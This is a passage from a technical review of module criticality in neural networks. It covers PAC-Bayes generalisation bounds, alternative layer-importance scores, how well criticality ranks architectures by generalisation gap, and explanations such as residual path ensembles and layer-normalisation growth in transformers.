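Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, propose a fuller fix for the theory behind criticality. The theory measures the gap between a distribution of weights fixed before training and one found by training, and rescaling can make that gap arbitrarily large. They search for the rescaling of both distributions that minimises the gap. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically made the gap about four times smaller and the resulting bounds about twice as tight. Applying this to criticality would mean rescaling the starting weights along with the trained ones, which would require an additional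 search.

Other researchers have built the invariance into the measure itself. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) proves that a given kind of rescaling does not affect a sharpness measure if it leaves the set of directions tested unchanged. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the loss curvature, and reports that it does not depend on such rescaling and correlates strongly with generalisation. Both papers measure flatness around the trained weights, so neither measures how far a module's weights could move back towards their initial values.

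### Other ways to score a module

Most other scores don't need the starting weights, which makes them easier to use on published models.

| Score | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Module criticality | Starting weights and many passes through training data | Interactions between modules; depends on the threshold and weight scale |
| Drop after ablation | One evaluation per module | How much of the module's training the network needs |
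| Curvature of the loss | First or second derivatives at the trained weights | The effect of large changes |
| Change in activations | Sample inputs, without labels | Whether the change affects the answer |

The most direct measure is the drop in performance after ablation. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) corrects this drop for guessing by calculating the share of above-chance accuracy lost when a layer is removed. On a test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If a model scores 65% intact and 45% without a layer, it loses 20 of its 40 points above chance, so the layer scores 0.5. A negative score means the model does better without the layer. The score is meaningless if the intact model does no better than chance.

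Other studies report the rise in perplexity, which has no upper limit and can produce misleading ratios. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed each layer of a small language model in turn, and the change in perplexity ranged from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 63,419%. The paper describes one layer as about a million times more important than another, but removing the second layer lowered perplexity, so the ratio has no clear meaning.

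Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, compared ablation with a simplified form of criticality that leaves out the noise and the distance. For each attention or feed-forward unit in a translation model, they found the smallest α that kept the loss of translation quality below half a point of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The two scores mostly agreed, but the lowest feed-forward layers of the decoder, which writes the translation, scored high on ablation and low on criticality. Removing these layers harmed the translations, but their weights could move a long way back towards their starting values with little loss of quality.

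Curvature scores estimate the damage from changing a module's weights without making the change. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the loss, one for every pair of weights. At a minimum of the loss, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Random noise of size σ raises it on average by σ²/2 times the sum of H's diagonal. The noise tolerance in module criticality is therefore closely related to curvature, though it is measured by wrong answers instead of loss and can be tested with larger changes.

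A convolution with 36,864 weights has a Hessian with about 1.36 billion entries. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) describes two older methods for estimating how much the loss rises when weights are removed. Optimal Brain Damage uses only the Hessian's diagonal, while Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the full Hessian and is more accurate. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. For example, if the loss is (a + b − 2)² and both weights are 1, removing both raises the loss from 0 to 4, but the diagonal alone gives an estimated rise of 2. Fisher information, another common substitute for the full Hessian, uses squared first derivatives of the network's log-probabilities and approximates the Hessian when the network fits its data well.

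Rescaling affects these scores differently. Dividing a layer's weights by c multiplies the curvature by c² and divides each squared weight by c². The estimated increase in loss from removing a weight is half its curvature times its squared value, so it stays the same. A removal score can therefore avoid the problem that Dinh and colleagues found in flatness.

Scores based on activations often take the least compute. A common one is the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If a layer adds a perpendicular signal of length 10 to an input of length 100, the similarity is 0.995 and the layer looks unimportant. But that small addition may determine the model's answer, so *Rethinking Layer Relevance* measures accuracy directly.

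Several recent scores are meant to account for interactions. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) averages a feed-forward layer's importance over many configurations in which that layer is inactive. It standardises the scores within each model, so they rank layers but can't show whether one model is more fragile than another. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all the groups of other parts it could join. TinyLlama, a small language model, has 704 attention heads (the parallel parts of its attention units) and therefore 2⁷⁰⁴ possible groups. Because there are so many, the calculation considers only the 247,456 pairs and can miss effects that need three or more heads.

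*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) separates two properties that researchers often call importance. "Necessity" is the rise in loss when a model skips a layer, and "plasticity" is how strongly further training concentrates its changes in that layer. Module criticality combines elements of both, since it multiplies how far training moved a module's weights by how precisely the network requires those weights to be set.

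## Does criticality tell us which networks will generalise better?

If most of a network's modules can return to their initial weights without hurting performance, the network has learned less from its training examples than its size suggests, so we might expect a smaller gap between its training error and its test error. Zhang and colleagues made this point with a short argument based on counting weights. Chatterji and colleagues proved a related theorem, then tested whether network criticality, the sum of the criticalities of all modules, ranks real networks correctly by how well they generalise.

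### Counting fewer weights

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with high probability, test error is no larger than training error plus a penalty. In the simplest bounds for neural networks, the penalty B depends on the number of weights, m, and the number of training examples, n:

test error ≤ training error + B(m, n)

The penalty rises with m and falls as n grows. It rises with m because a network with more adjustable weights can fit more patterns that arise by chance.

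Suppose that a share ρ of the weights can return to their starting values and that this raises training error by at most ε. Those weights then hold nothing from the training data, so Zhang and colleagues leave them out of the count. For the rewound network, the bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n)

The argument requires us to know which layers are robust before we see the training data, since otherwise the choice of layers is fitted to the data. Zhang and colleagues consider the patterns regular enough to predict from the architecture. Alternatively, a researcher could write down K guesses in advance and use the best one, but this adds to the bound a term that grows with the logarithm of K. It must also be safe to rewind the weights of all the chosen layers together, and in the joint experiments this worked for only about half of the layers.

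Leaving out half of the weights doesn't help much. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has about 220 weights per training image. Penalties of this kind are typically at least on the order of √(m/n), which is about 15 here and about 10 with half of the weights left out. An error rate can't exceed 1, so both values are vacuous, meaning they rule nothing out. To bring √(m/n) below 1, more than 99.5% of the weights would have to be safe to rewind together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on counting are usually vacuous for deep networks, and add that most of the alternatives proposed in the preceding years gave even worse values.

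### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

Counting treats each weight as either fully used or not used at all. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead increase with how much training changed the weights.

We need to add some penalty to the training error because it is a biased estimate of the error on new examples. If someone fixed a network's weights before seeing any examples, its error on 50,000 random examples would be close to its error on new ones, just as a poll of 50,000 random voters would come close to the election result. Training fits the weights to those 50,000 examples, so we can no longer assume the two errors are close.

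A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over the weights. The prior, P, has to be fixed without looking at the training data. The posterior, Q, may depend on the data in any way and, despite its name, need not come from Bayes' rule. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln[Q(w)/P(w)] over weights w drawn from Q

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that were unlikely under P. For a single weight, the divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart is d²/(2σ²). If d is 1, the divergence is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 50 when σ is 0.1. Moving a weight further therefore increases the divergence, and the increase is larger if the weight has to be set precisely.

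Chatterji and colleagues start from a theorem that McAllester published in 1999. In its simpler form, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

Both averages are over networks with weights drawn at random from Q. The bound can fail if the training set is unrepresentative, and δ is the accepted risk of that happening. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln(n/δ) is only about 14, so the KL divergence largely determines how much the bound adds to the training error. A divergence of 1,000 adds about ten percentage points, and one of 100,000 adds 100.

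### From the prior to criticality

Chatterji and colleagues centre the prior for each module i on its starting weights, θᵢ⁰. This is allowed because those weights are random and exist before training. They centre the posterior on the mixture θᵢ(αᵢ), which lies part of the way back from the trained weights to the starting ones, and give it a standard deviation of σᵢ. If the prior has standard deviation sᵢ and the module has kᵢ weights, the module contributes

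½ [(kᵢσᵢ² + αᵢ²‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²)/sᵢ² − kᵢ + kᵢ ln(sᵢ²/σᵢ²)]

to the KL divergence. The total is the sum over all modules.

The next step is to choose sᵢ. The expression is smallest when sᵢ² = σᵢ² + αᵢ²‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²/kᵢ. The first two terms in the brackets then cancel, which leaves

½ kᵢ ln[1 + αᵢ²‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²/(kᵢσᵢ²)]

This choice makes the prior depend on the trained weights through sᵢ, which the bound does not allow. Chatterji and colleagues solve this by fixing a fine grid of possible values in advance and making the bound hold for all of them at once. They can then use a grid value close to the best one. This adds at most ½ per module to the KL divergence, along with some logarithmic terms.

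Putting the total KL divergence into McAllester's inequality gives the main theorem. Because ln(1 + x) is never larger than x, the KL divergence is at most half of Σ αᵢ²‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²/σᵢ², apart from the small extra terms. Each term of this sum is the ratio that defines a module's criticality.

So far, the guarantee covers only a perturbed network, in which every module has moved part of the way back and received random noise. The argument about counting weights has the same limitation, since it covers only the rewound network. To reach the network that someone would actually use, Chatterji and colleagues conjecture that moving weights towards their starting values and adding noise does not improve test error, for almost any realistic data and any known gradient-based training method. If so, a limit on the perturbed network's test error is also a limit on the original's:

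test error ≤ ε + √[(μ′/4 + ln(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1)]

Here ε is the highest average training error allowed for the perturbed network, and μ′ is the smallest value of the sum for which the error stays within this limit.

Moving the modules of a ResNet-18 back towards their initial weights steadily raised both training and test error, which is some evidence for the conjecture. But the conjecture is doubtful for networks that have fitted wrong labels or trained for too long. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* found that rewinding the last layer of an overtrained AlexNet to an earlier epoch recovered some of its lost test accuracy. This isn't a strict counterexample, because the experiment followed the path of training rather than the straight line in the theorem, but it shows that undoing part of training can help.

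### Putting in real values

For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, network criticality was about 220,000. Dividing a quarter of that (55,000) by 49,999 gives 1.10, whose square root is 1.05. Adding the threshold ε of 0.1 gives a limit of 115% on the test error. The network's actual generalisation gap was 4.6%.

Among the nine architectures that Chatterji and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 had the lowest criticality, 170,000, which gives a limit on error of about 102%. A much narrower ResNet-18 in their appendix had a criticality of 100,000 and a limit of about 81%. That limit is not strictly vacuous, but it is only slightly below the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes. A limit of 20% would require a criticality of about 2,000.

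Even these figures are too favourable. The bound requires the joint measure μ′, which would normally be larger than the published criticalities, because those come from separate searches.

The paper's appendix also derives a bound for convolutional networks that needs no random noise. It replaces the measured noise tolerance with a formula based on the layers' operator norms and the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. Chatterji and colleagues note that bounds of this type are numerically much looser but show more clearly which properties of a network matter. Neither version is currently useful for predicting test error. Criticality might still help rank networks, because a measure can be far too large for every network and still put them in the right order.

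### Ranking nine architectures

As a first check, Chatterji and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained with 20% of the labels randomly changed. The network trained on correct labels had lower error (4.62% versus 35%) and lower criticality. However, they trained the other network without weight decay or the random flips and crops they used elsewhere, which could partly explain the difference in criticality.

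They then trained nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The fully connected networks each have two hidden layers, with the widths shown.

| Network | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Criticality, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Criticality, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
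| ResNet-18 | 4.6% | 220,000 | 30.6% | 1,600,000 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3% | 170,000 | 29.3% | 1,400,000 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4% | 630,000 | 25.5% | 1,300,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 180,000 | 31.1% | 1,900,000 |
| VGG-16 | 7.5% | 270,000 | 32.7% | 4,600,000 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.8% | 410,000 | 35.3% | 2,600,000 |
| VGG-11 | 8.5% | 280,000 | 43.5% | 240,000 |
| Fully connected (10,000 and 2,000) | 26.5% | 6,200,000 | 53.2% | 23,000,000 |
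| Fully connected (5,000 and 1,000) | 29.8% | 5,700,000 | 57.6% | 12,000,000 |

To score the rankings, they used Kendall's τ. Take every pair of networks, and count how often the one with the higher criticality also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for a random one. Of the 36 pairs that nine networks form, criticality ranked 28 correctly and 8 wrongly on each dataset, so τ was 0.55 both times.

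This was the best result among the measures tested. The closest alternative was a PAC-Bayes measure that uses the same sum without the factor α², so it reflects noise tolerance but not how far modules can move back. It scored 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on CIFAR-100. The squared distance from the starting weights scored 0.38 and 0.33, and the number of weights scored 0.16 and 0. Measures based on the size of the weight matrices had negative scores, meaning they tended to rank the networks backwards.

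The two fully connected networks inflate these scores. Their generalisation gaps and criticalities are far larger than those of the seven convolutional networks, so the 14 pairs that contain one network of each type are easy to rank. Criticality, the PAC-Bayes measure and distance all rank them correctly. A measure that recorded only whether a network was fully connected would also rank those 14 pairs correctly, tie on the other 22, and score 0.39.

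Recomputing τ from the published values for the seven convolutional networks alone gives a different picture.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, all nine | CIFAR-10, seven | CIFAR-100, all nine | CIFAR-100, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network criticality | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| PAC-Bayes without α² | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.24 |
| Distance from start | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.33 | −0.05 |

The columns for all nine networks hold the published scores, although distance on CIFAR-10 works out at 0.33 from the published values, not 0.38.

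Criticality still ranks first, and its advantage over the PAC-Bayes measure suggests that allowing modules to move back towards their initial weights is useful. But it now orders only 14 of 21 pairs correctly. A random ordering of seven networks would do at least as well about 19% of the time, compared with about 2% for the original score on nine networks. The results on the two datasets are also not independent, because they come from the same architectures.

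With so few networks compared, a single one can have a large effect on the result. ResNet-101 is in four of the seven wrongly ordered pairs on CIFAR-10, and VGG-11 is in six of the seven on CIFAR-100. Chatterji and colleagues highlight that criticality identified ResNet-101 as the best network on CIFAR-100, but VGG-11 had an even lower criticality despite having the largest generalisation gap of any convolutional network. The correct order is also uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the gaps of ResNet-34, ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 are within 0.3 percentage points of each other, and each has a standard error of about a quarter of a point because the test set has only 10,000 images.

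### Changing only the width

The nine architectures differ in depth, width and layer type. In a better-controlled experiment in the appendix, Chatterji and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in the number of channels. The widest had eight times as many as the narrowest.

| Width on CIFAR-10 | Gap | Squared distance from start | Network criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
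| 1× | 6.27% | 1,409 | 100,000 |
| 2× | 5.13% | 2,253 | 130,000 |
| 4× | 4.61% | 3,430 | 220,000 |
| 8× | 2.88% | 5,365 | 670,000 |

The wider networks generalised better, but their criticality was higher. Criticality therefore ranked the networks in exactly the wrong order (τ = −1), as did every other measure in the study. On CIFAR-100, criticality and the PAC-Bayes measure both scored −0.66, while the remaining measures, including the number of weights, scored −0.33.

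Network criticality rises with width here, which is a serious problem for criticality as an explanation of generalisation. The rewinding experiments had suggested that extra width makes individual layers more tolerant. Between the narrowest and widest ResNet-18, the squared distance almost quadrupled, but the number of weights rose about 64-fold, so the average weight moved less. Criticality rose nearly sevenfold, so α²/σ² must also have increased on average. This means the wider networks needed to stay closer to their trained weights, tolerated less noise on each weight, or both.

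Chatterji and colleagues describe the task as more challenging because the networks differ only in width, and they leave refining the measure to future work. Difficulty might explain a score near zero, but the measure ranks the four CIFAR-10 networks in exactly the reverse order. Even with so few networks, that result is more informative because it suggests that the measure responds to width in the wrong direction.

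### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) had already tested 40 such measures on far more than nine networks. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures, which are based on how the loss responds to changes in the weights, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and the product of the layers' operator norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap.

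Jiang and colleagues also showed how an overall τ can mislead. In their experiments, a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly and otherwise guesses would score 0.362 overall, because depth affects generalisation. They therefore calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all settings. On this stricter score, the depth measure falls to 0.11. The fully connected networks in the comparison of nine architectures cause the same kind of inflation.

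Their advice also applies to other evidence for criticality. They caution against drawing conclusions from training with different shares of random labels, because this changes the dataset artificially. They also warn against varying only one or two settings, since a setting such as width may change both the measure and the generalisation gap without any causal link between the two. The second warning applies to the width test. If criticality had ranked the four networks correctly, that would have been weak evidence that it explains generalisation. Its failure is still informative, because a measure that explains the gap should not rise as the gap falls.

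An average over many settings can still hide failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory should hold across all the settings it claims to cover, so they judged each measure by its worst result. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For every measure, there was at least one type of change in settings where it was always wrong about whether generalisation would improve or worsen.

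Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. None was consistently reliable for changes to width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large fraction of cases. The reversed ranking of the four ResNet-18s fits this pattern, so criticality shares a weakness with the measures it was meant to improve on.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a correct prediction need not reveal a cause. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary that leaves as much room as possible on either side. One can bound its error using the size of its weights. But multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the boundary, and hence the error, unchanged, so their size is informative only because of how the training method sets it. Low criticality might likewise accompany a small generalisation gap without helping to produce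 it. Chatterji and colleagues suggest penalising criticality during training or using it to search for better architectures, but they do not report trying either. Even training with a penalty would not settle whether criticality affects generalisation, because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a penalty can make training harder in ways unrelated to the measure.

*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) focuses on measures that, like module criticality, apply to single layers. It compares them across different models, datasets and stages of training, with the aim of tuning networks layer by layer. It also provides GenProb, a collection of trained models on which others can test new measures.

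### Small changes in training and corrupted images

Newer studies have added further requirements for measures of generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, because a small change in training can alter them drastically while test error hardly changes. For a ResNet-50 trained on small images of clothing, they calculated the path norm, which adds up the strength of all routes from input to output. With one training method, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. Switching to Adam, another training method, at the same learning rate lowered it to around 0.1, and it no longer fell steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000.

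Their results on distance from the starting weights are more relevant to criticality, because its formula includes that distance. When they trained with Adam, the distance kept growing after the network had classified every training image correctly. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed nearly constant, and test error was similar in both cases. Criticality need not grow with the distance, because if the network also tolerates proportionally more noise as the weights grow, the ratio of distance to noise could stay fairly steady. Finding out would require measuring it. Chatterji and colleagues found that Adam leaves the pattern of critical modules similar, but that check does not cover the size of the total criticality.

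Zhang and Louis also test whether a measure is higher on harder datasets. One standard PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same values for MNIST, the clothing images and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors differed clearly. Criticality does better on the published figures, as it is higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for all nine architectures except VGG-11. But the plain distance from the start and the PAC-Bayes measure without α² are higher for all nine, so this test gives no reason to prefer criticality.

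Zhang and Louis accept that the training method affects generalisation, but they think a good measure should respond to a change in training only where it alters what the network does. Stability alone does not make a measure good. The number of weights scored as almost perfectly stable in their tests, but it cannot explain why two networks of the same architecture generalise differently. A tight bound also does not prove that a measure captures the cause of generalisation. They examined a recent bound that gives unusually low limits and found that its complexity term, which should reflect the difficulty of learning, barely changed with the amount of training data.

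In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the measures still work on degraded images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then tested them on versions of its images with added corruptions or small perturbations. Measures that worked on clean images did not always work on altered ones. Their reliability also depended on which training setting differed between the networks. For one architecture, many measures ranked networks with different learning rates no better than chance, but more of them worked when the networks differed in weight decay.

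Jiang and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues, Zhang and Louis, and Nakai and colleagues did not evaluate module criticality, possibly in part because it takes so much computation. Even with a shortened search, calculating it for a single ResNet-18 takes roughly 20 times as many passes through the training data as training the network for 100 epochs. Calculating it for 10,000 networks would take far more computation than training them.

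Nakai and colleagues did include a measure related to criticality that takes less computation. It adds noise to all the weights, takes the largest rise in loss over several random draws, and multiplies this by the typical distance of the weights from their starting values. Like criticality, it combines sensitivity to noise with distance, but it treats the network as a whole and never moves a module back towards its starting values. They used each measure to pick one trained network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images. On a scale where 0 is the best network in the set and 1 the worst, the networks picked by this measure averaged 0.132, the lowest of all the measures in their main comparison, while random choice averaged 0.394.

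This mildly and indirectly supports combining the two ingredients. Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory because they kept only networks with very low training loss and had not fixed that limit in advance. A network with a small gap can also have low accuracy. Picking the network with the best accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.178, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Someone who only wants to choose between trained networks may therefore do nearly as well with a set of held-out images, which requires neither the starting weights nor a search over noise levels.

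## Why are some modules critical and others not?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a trained network can do without some of its modules: the network's wiring, its spare capacity, the size of the updates during training, how it normalises its signals, and how much each layer helps to separate the classes. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of critical modules, and none explains all the results of the rewinding experiments.

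### Many paths through a residual network

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) attributes residual networks' tolerance of layer deletion to the number of paths from input to output. At each residual block, a signal can go through the block's layers or around them, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. Deleting one block's layers closes the four paths that run through them and leaves the other four open. A plain chain of layers has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

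The eight paths are not separate networks. If every block only multiplied its input by a matrix, the output would be the exact sum of eight terms, one for each path. Real blocks also apply nonlinear functions, so a block's response to the sum of two signals differs from the sum of its responses to each.

To test the idea, Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks and a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion. Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG network's accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, accuracy fell noticeably only when the deleted block was one of the few that change the size of the data, and the drop was modest. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave similar results.

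The size-changing blocks are probably exceptions because their shortcuts cannot pass the input on unchanged. Most blocks adjust an existing representation, but these have to produce a new one for the rest of the stage. Deleting their layers leaves only the shortcut's simple conversion of the input.

Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at random. Error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, as it does when networks are removed from an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, apparently by mistake). This raised error from about 6% to around 20%. Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe loss of accuracy. They also swapped random pairs of blocks that handle data of the same shape, and error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

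Most paths run through about half of the blocks, but shorter paths matter more in training. The gradient passed back along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, so almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. To test this, Veit and colleagues trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each step. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

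This helps to explain why the network survives some deletions. If we delete d of n blocks, the share of paths of length x that remain is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. After ten deletions from 54 blocks, about 34% of the five-block paths and 10% of the ten-block paths remain, but only 0.04% of the 27-block paths. After 20 deletions, only about 0.5% of the ten-block paths are left.

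Later work supports parts of this account. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel sets of layers in each block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights. An eight-layer version had a higher error of 7.37%, so some depth was still useful. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble-like behaviour changes during training, typically through the scaling factors in batch normalisation. For language models, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that many similar layers reduce error by averaging. The squared error of an average of independent estimates also falls in inverse proportion to the number of estimates.

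However, counting paths cannot explain why one residual block matters more than another. Every block lies on exactly half of the paths, and on as many paths of each length as any other block, so all blocks should be equally important. Yet in the rewinding experiments, the earlier blocks of a stage were more sensitive than the later ones. The later layers of VGG networks also tolerated rewinding even though they had no shortcuts, so the wiring cannot be the only source of robustness. A rewound layer still transforms its input, often in a way that later layers can use.

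### Spare capacity

A wide network on an easy task may be able to fit its training data while most of its layers stay near their random starting weights. If so, modules should become more tolerant as networks get wider and less tolerant as tasks get harder. Zhang and colleagues found broadly this pattern when they varied width and compared datasets.

Their results for deeper ResNets support the same conclusion. The table shows the average rise in test error from rewinding one residual block, excluding the first block of each stage.

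| Network | Blocks rewound, one at a time | Rise on CIFAR-10 | Rise on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 1.37 points | 3.80 points |
| ResNet-101 | 29 | 0.34 points | 1.06 points |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 0.20 points | 0.68 points |

Some of this fall is dilution, since each block is a smaller part of a deeper network. If dilution explained all of it, the average rise multiplied by the number of blocks would be the same for each network. On ImageNet, this total is about 46 points for ResNet-50 and about 31 for both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Dilution can therefore explain the fall from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, but the fall from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 is larger than dilution predicts.

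The theory of very wide networks suggests why weights might hardly move during training. Suppose an output is the sum of m random features, each equal to 1 or −1 and multiplied by its own weight, with the total divided by √m to keep its size reasonable. Training can raise the output by 1 by shifting every weight by 1/√m in the direction that increases the output, because m shifts of this size add √m before the division. Each weight then moves by 0.1 if there are 100 features and by 0.001 if there are a million.

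As the width grows, the output f comes to depend almost linearly on the changes in the weights:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ⁰) + Σ gₗ · (θₗ − θₗ⁰)

The sum has one term for each layer l, and gₗ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that layer's starting weights. Rewinding a layer removes its term. If the terms are of similar size, a deep network should still work after losing one but fail after losing many, which matches the joint rewinding experiments. The layers still matter even though their weights change little, because those changes contain everything the network has learned, and rewinding all the layers would erase it.

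The theory fits practice less well in other ways. Its terms are of similar size, so no layer should stand out, yet the first layer of the MNIST network was critical and the others were not. Zhang and colleagues also saw weights that moved little, but they conclude that layers of practical networks behave too differently to be treated alike. Some of the proofs require a width that grows as a power of the number of training examples. Even a width equal to that number would give each layer of the MNIST network 60,000 outputs instead of 256. In the infinite-width limit, layers also stop learning new features, which is a large part of what practical networks do.

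Spare capacity explains the number of modules a network can do without better than it explains which modules those are. Even the effect of width depends on the measure used, since total criticality rose with width across the four versions of ResNet-18 that Chatterji and colleagues compared.

### Larger updates near the input

Early layers might be critical because the corrections made in training can grow as they pass back from the output. If each layer made them 1.5 times larger, the first of four layers would receive corrections about 3.4 times (1.5³) as large as those the last layer receives.

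The MNIST results count against this explanation, because sensitivity fell abruptly after the first layer and had no obvious relation to how far the weights had moved. The abrupt fall alone is not conclusive. Test error counts only wrong answers, so it could drop suddenly at one layer even if disruption declined steadily, once the disruption became too small to change many answers. The lack of a relation to distance is harder to explain, although VGG-16 did show such a relation for the typical change.

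Adam provides another test because it divides each weight's correction by the recent typical size of that correction, so layers with larger corrections do not automatically take larger steps. When Chatterji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with Adam, the pattern of critical modules remained similar, which would be surprising if the size of the corrections were the main cause. In residual networks, the critical blocks are also spread over all the stages, and Veit and colleagues found that corrections shrink as they pass back through more blocks. Larger updates near the input may contribute to the pattern in some plain networks, but they are a poor general explanation.

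### The growing sum in transformers

Most current language models use Pre-LN, which applies layer normalisation before each attention or feed-forward unit. Layer normalisation rescales the list of numbers for a token to a standard spread. The unit computes F from this rescaled list, and the residual connection adds the result to the original:

new x = x + F(LN(x))

Each unit receives an input of the same size however large x has become, so its output also tends to stay about the same size while x keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates this effect for independent contributions of length 1. The sum of L such contributions has an expected squared length of L, so a new contribution needs a length of about √L to have a comparable effect. Adding a perpendicular contribution of length 1 turns the sum by 27 degrees after four contributions,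 but by less than 6 degrees after 100.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this growth to explain why later layers in many language models contribute little. When a unit's input changes, the residual connection passes on the change in full, while the part that goes through F is divided by σ, the spread of x. As σ grows, that second part shrinks and the unit comes closer to copying its input. The paper's plots of how outputs respond to inputs in LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, show that its later blocks are close to copying.

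The paper's abstract describes the variance, σ², as growing exponentially, but the proof gives exponential growth only as an upper bound, with linear growth as the lower bound. At each layer, the recursion in the proof multiplies σ² by 1 + 1/σ, which adds σ to it, so σ² grows roughly with the square of depth. Later blocks would still have less relative effect, but the claim that very deep layers do almost nothing relies on exponential growth.

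The best evidence for the role of normalisation comes from a controlled experiment by Sun and colleagues, who trained two versions of a language model with 130 million weights that differed only in whether they used Pre-LN or Post-LN. Post-LN, the older arrangement, normalises after adding the unit's output, so the sum cannot keep growing and each new addition shrinks the earlier ones. If normalisation causes the pattern, Post-LN should therefore make the early layers dispensable. Sun and colleagues could remove most single layers after the first from the Pre-LN model with negligible loss, whereas in the Post-LN model the early layers were dispensable and the later ones became critical.

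*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers in Pre-LN models, from 12 to 32. In the deeper models, the variance at the last layer was higher and the layers were less effective and more redundant. The deeper models also had more weights, so spare capacity could be part of the reason.

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to layer l by 1/√l. In the model with 130 million weights, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 without the scaling and about 25 with it. With the scaling, removing later layers did more damage, and the damage was more even across the network. In a model with 7 billion weights, the scaling lowered the training loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

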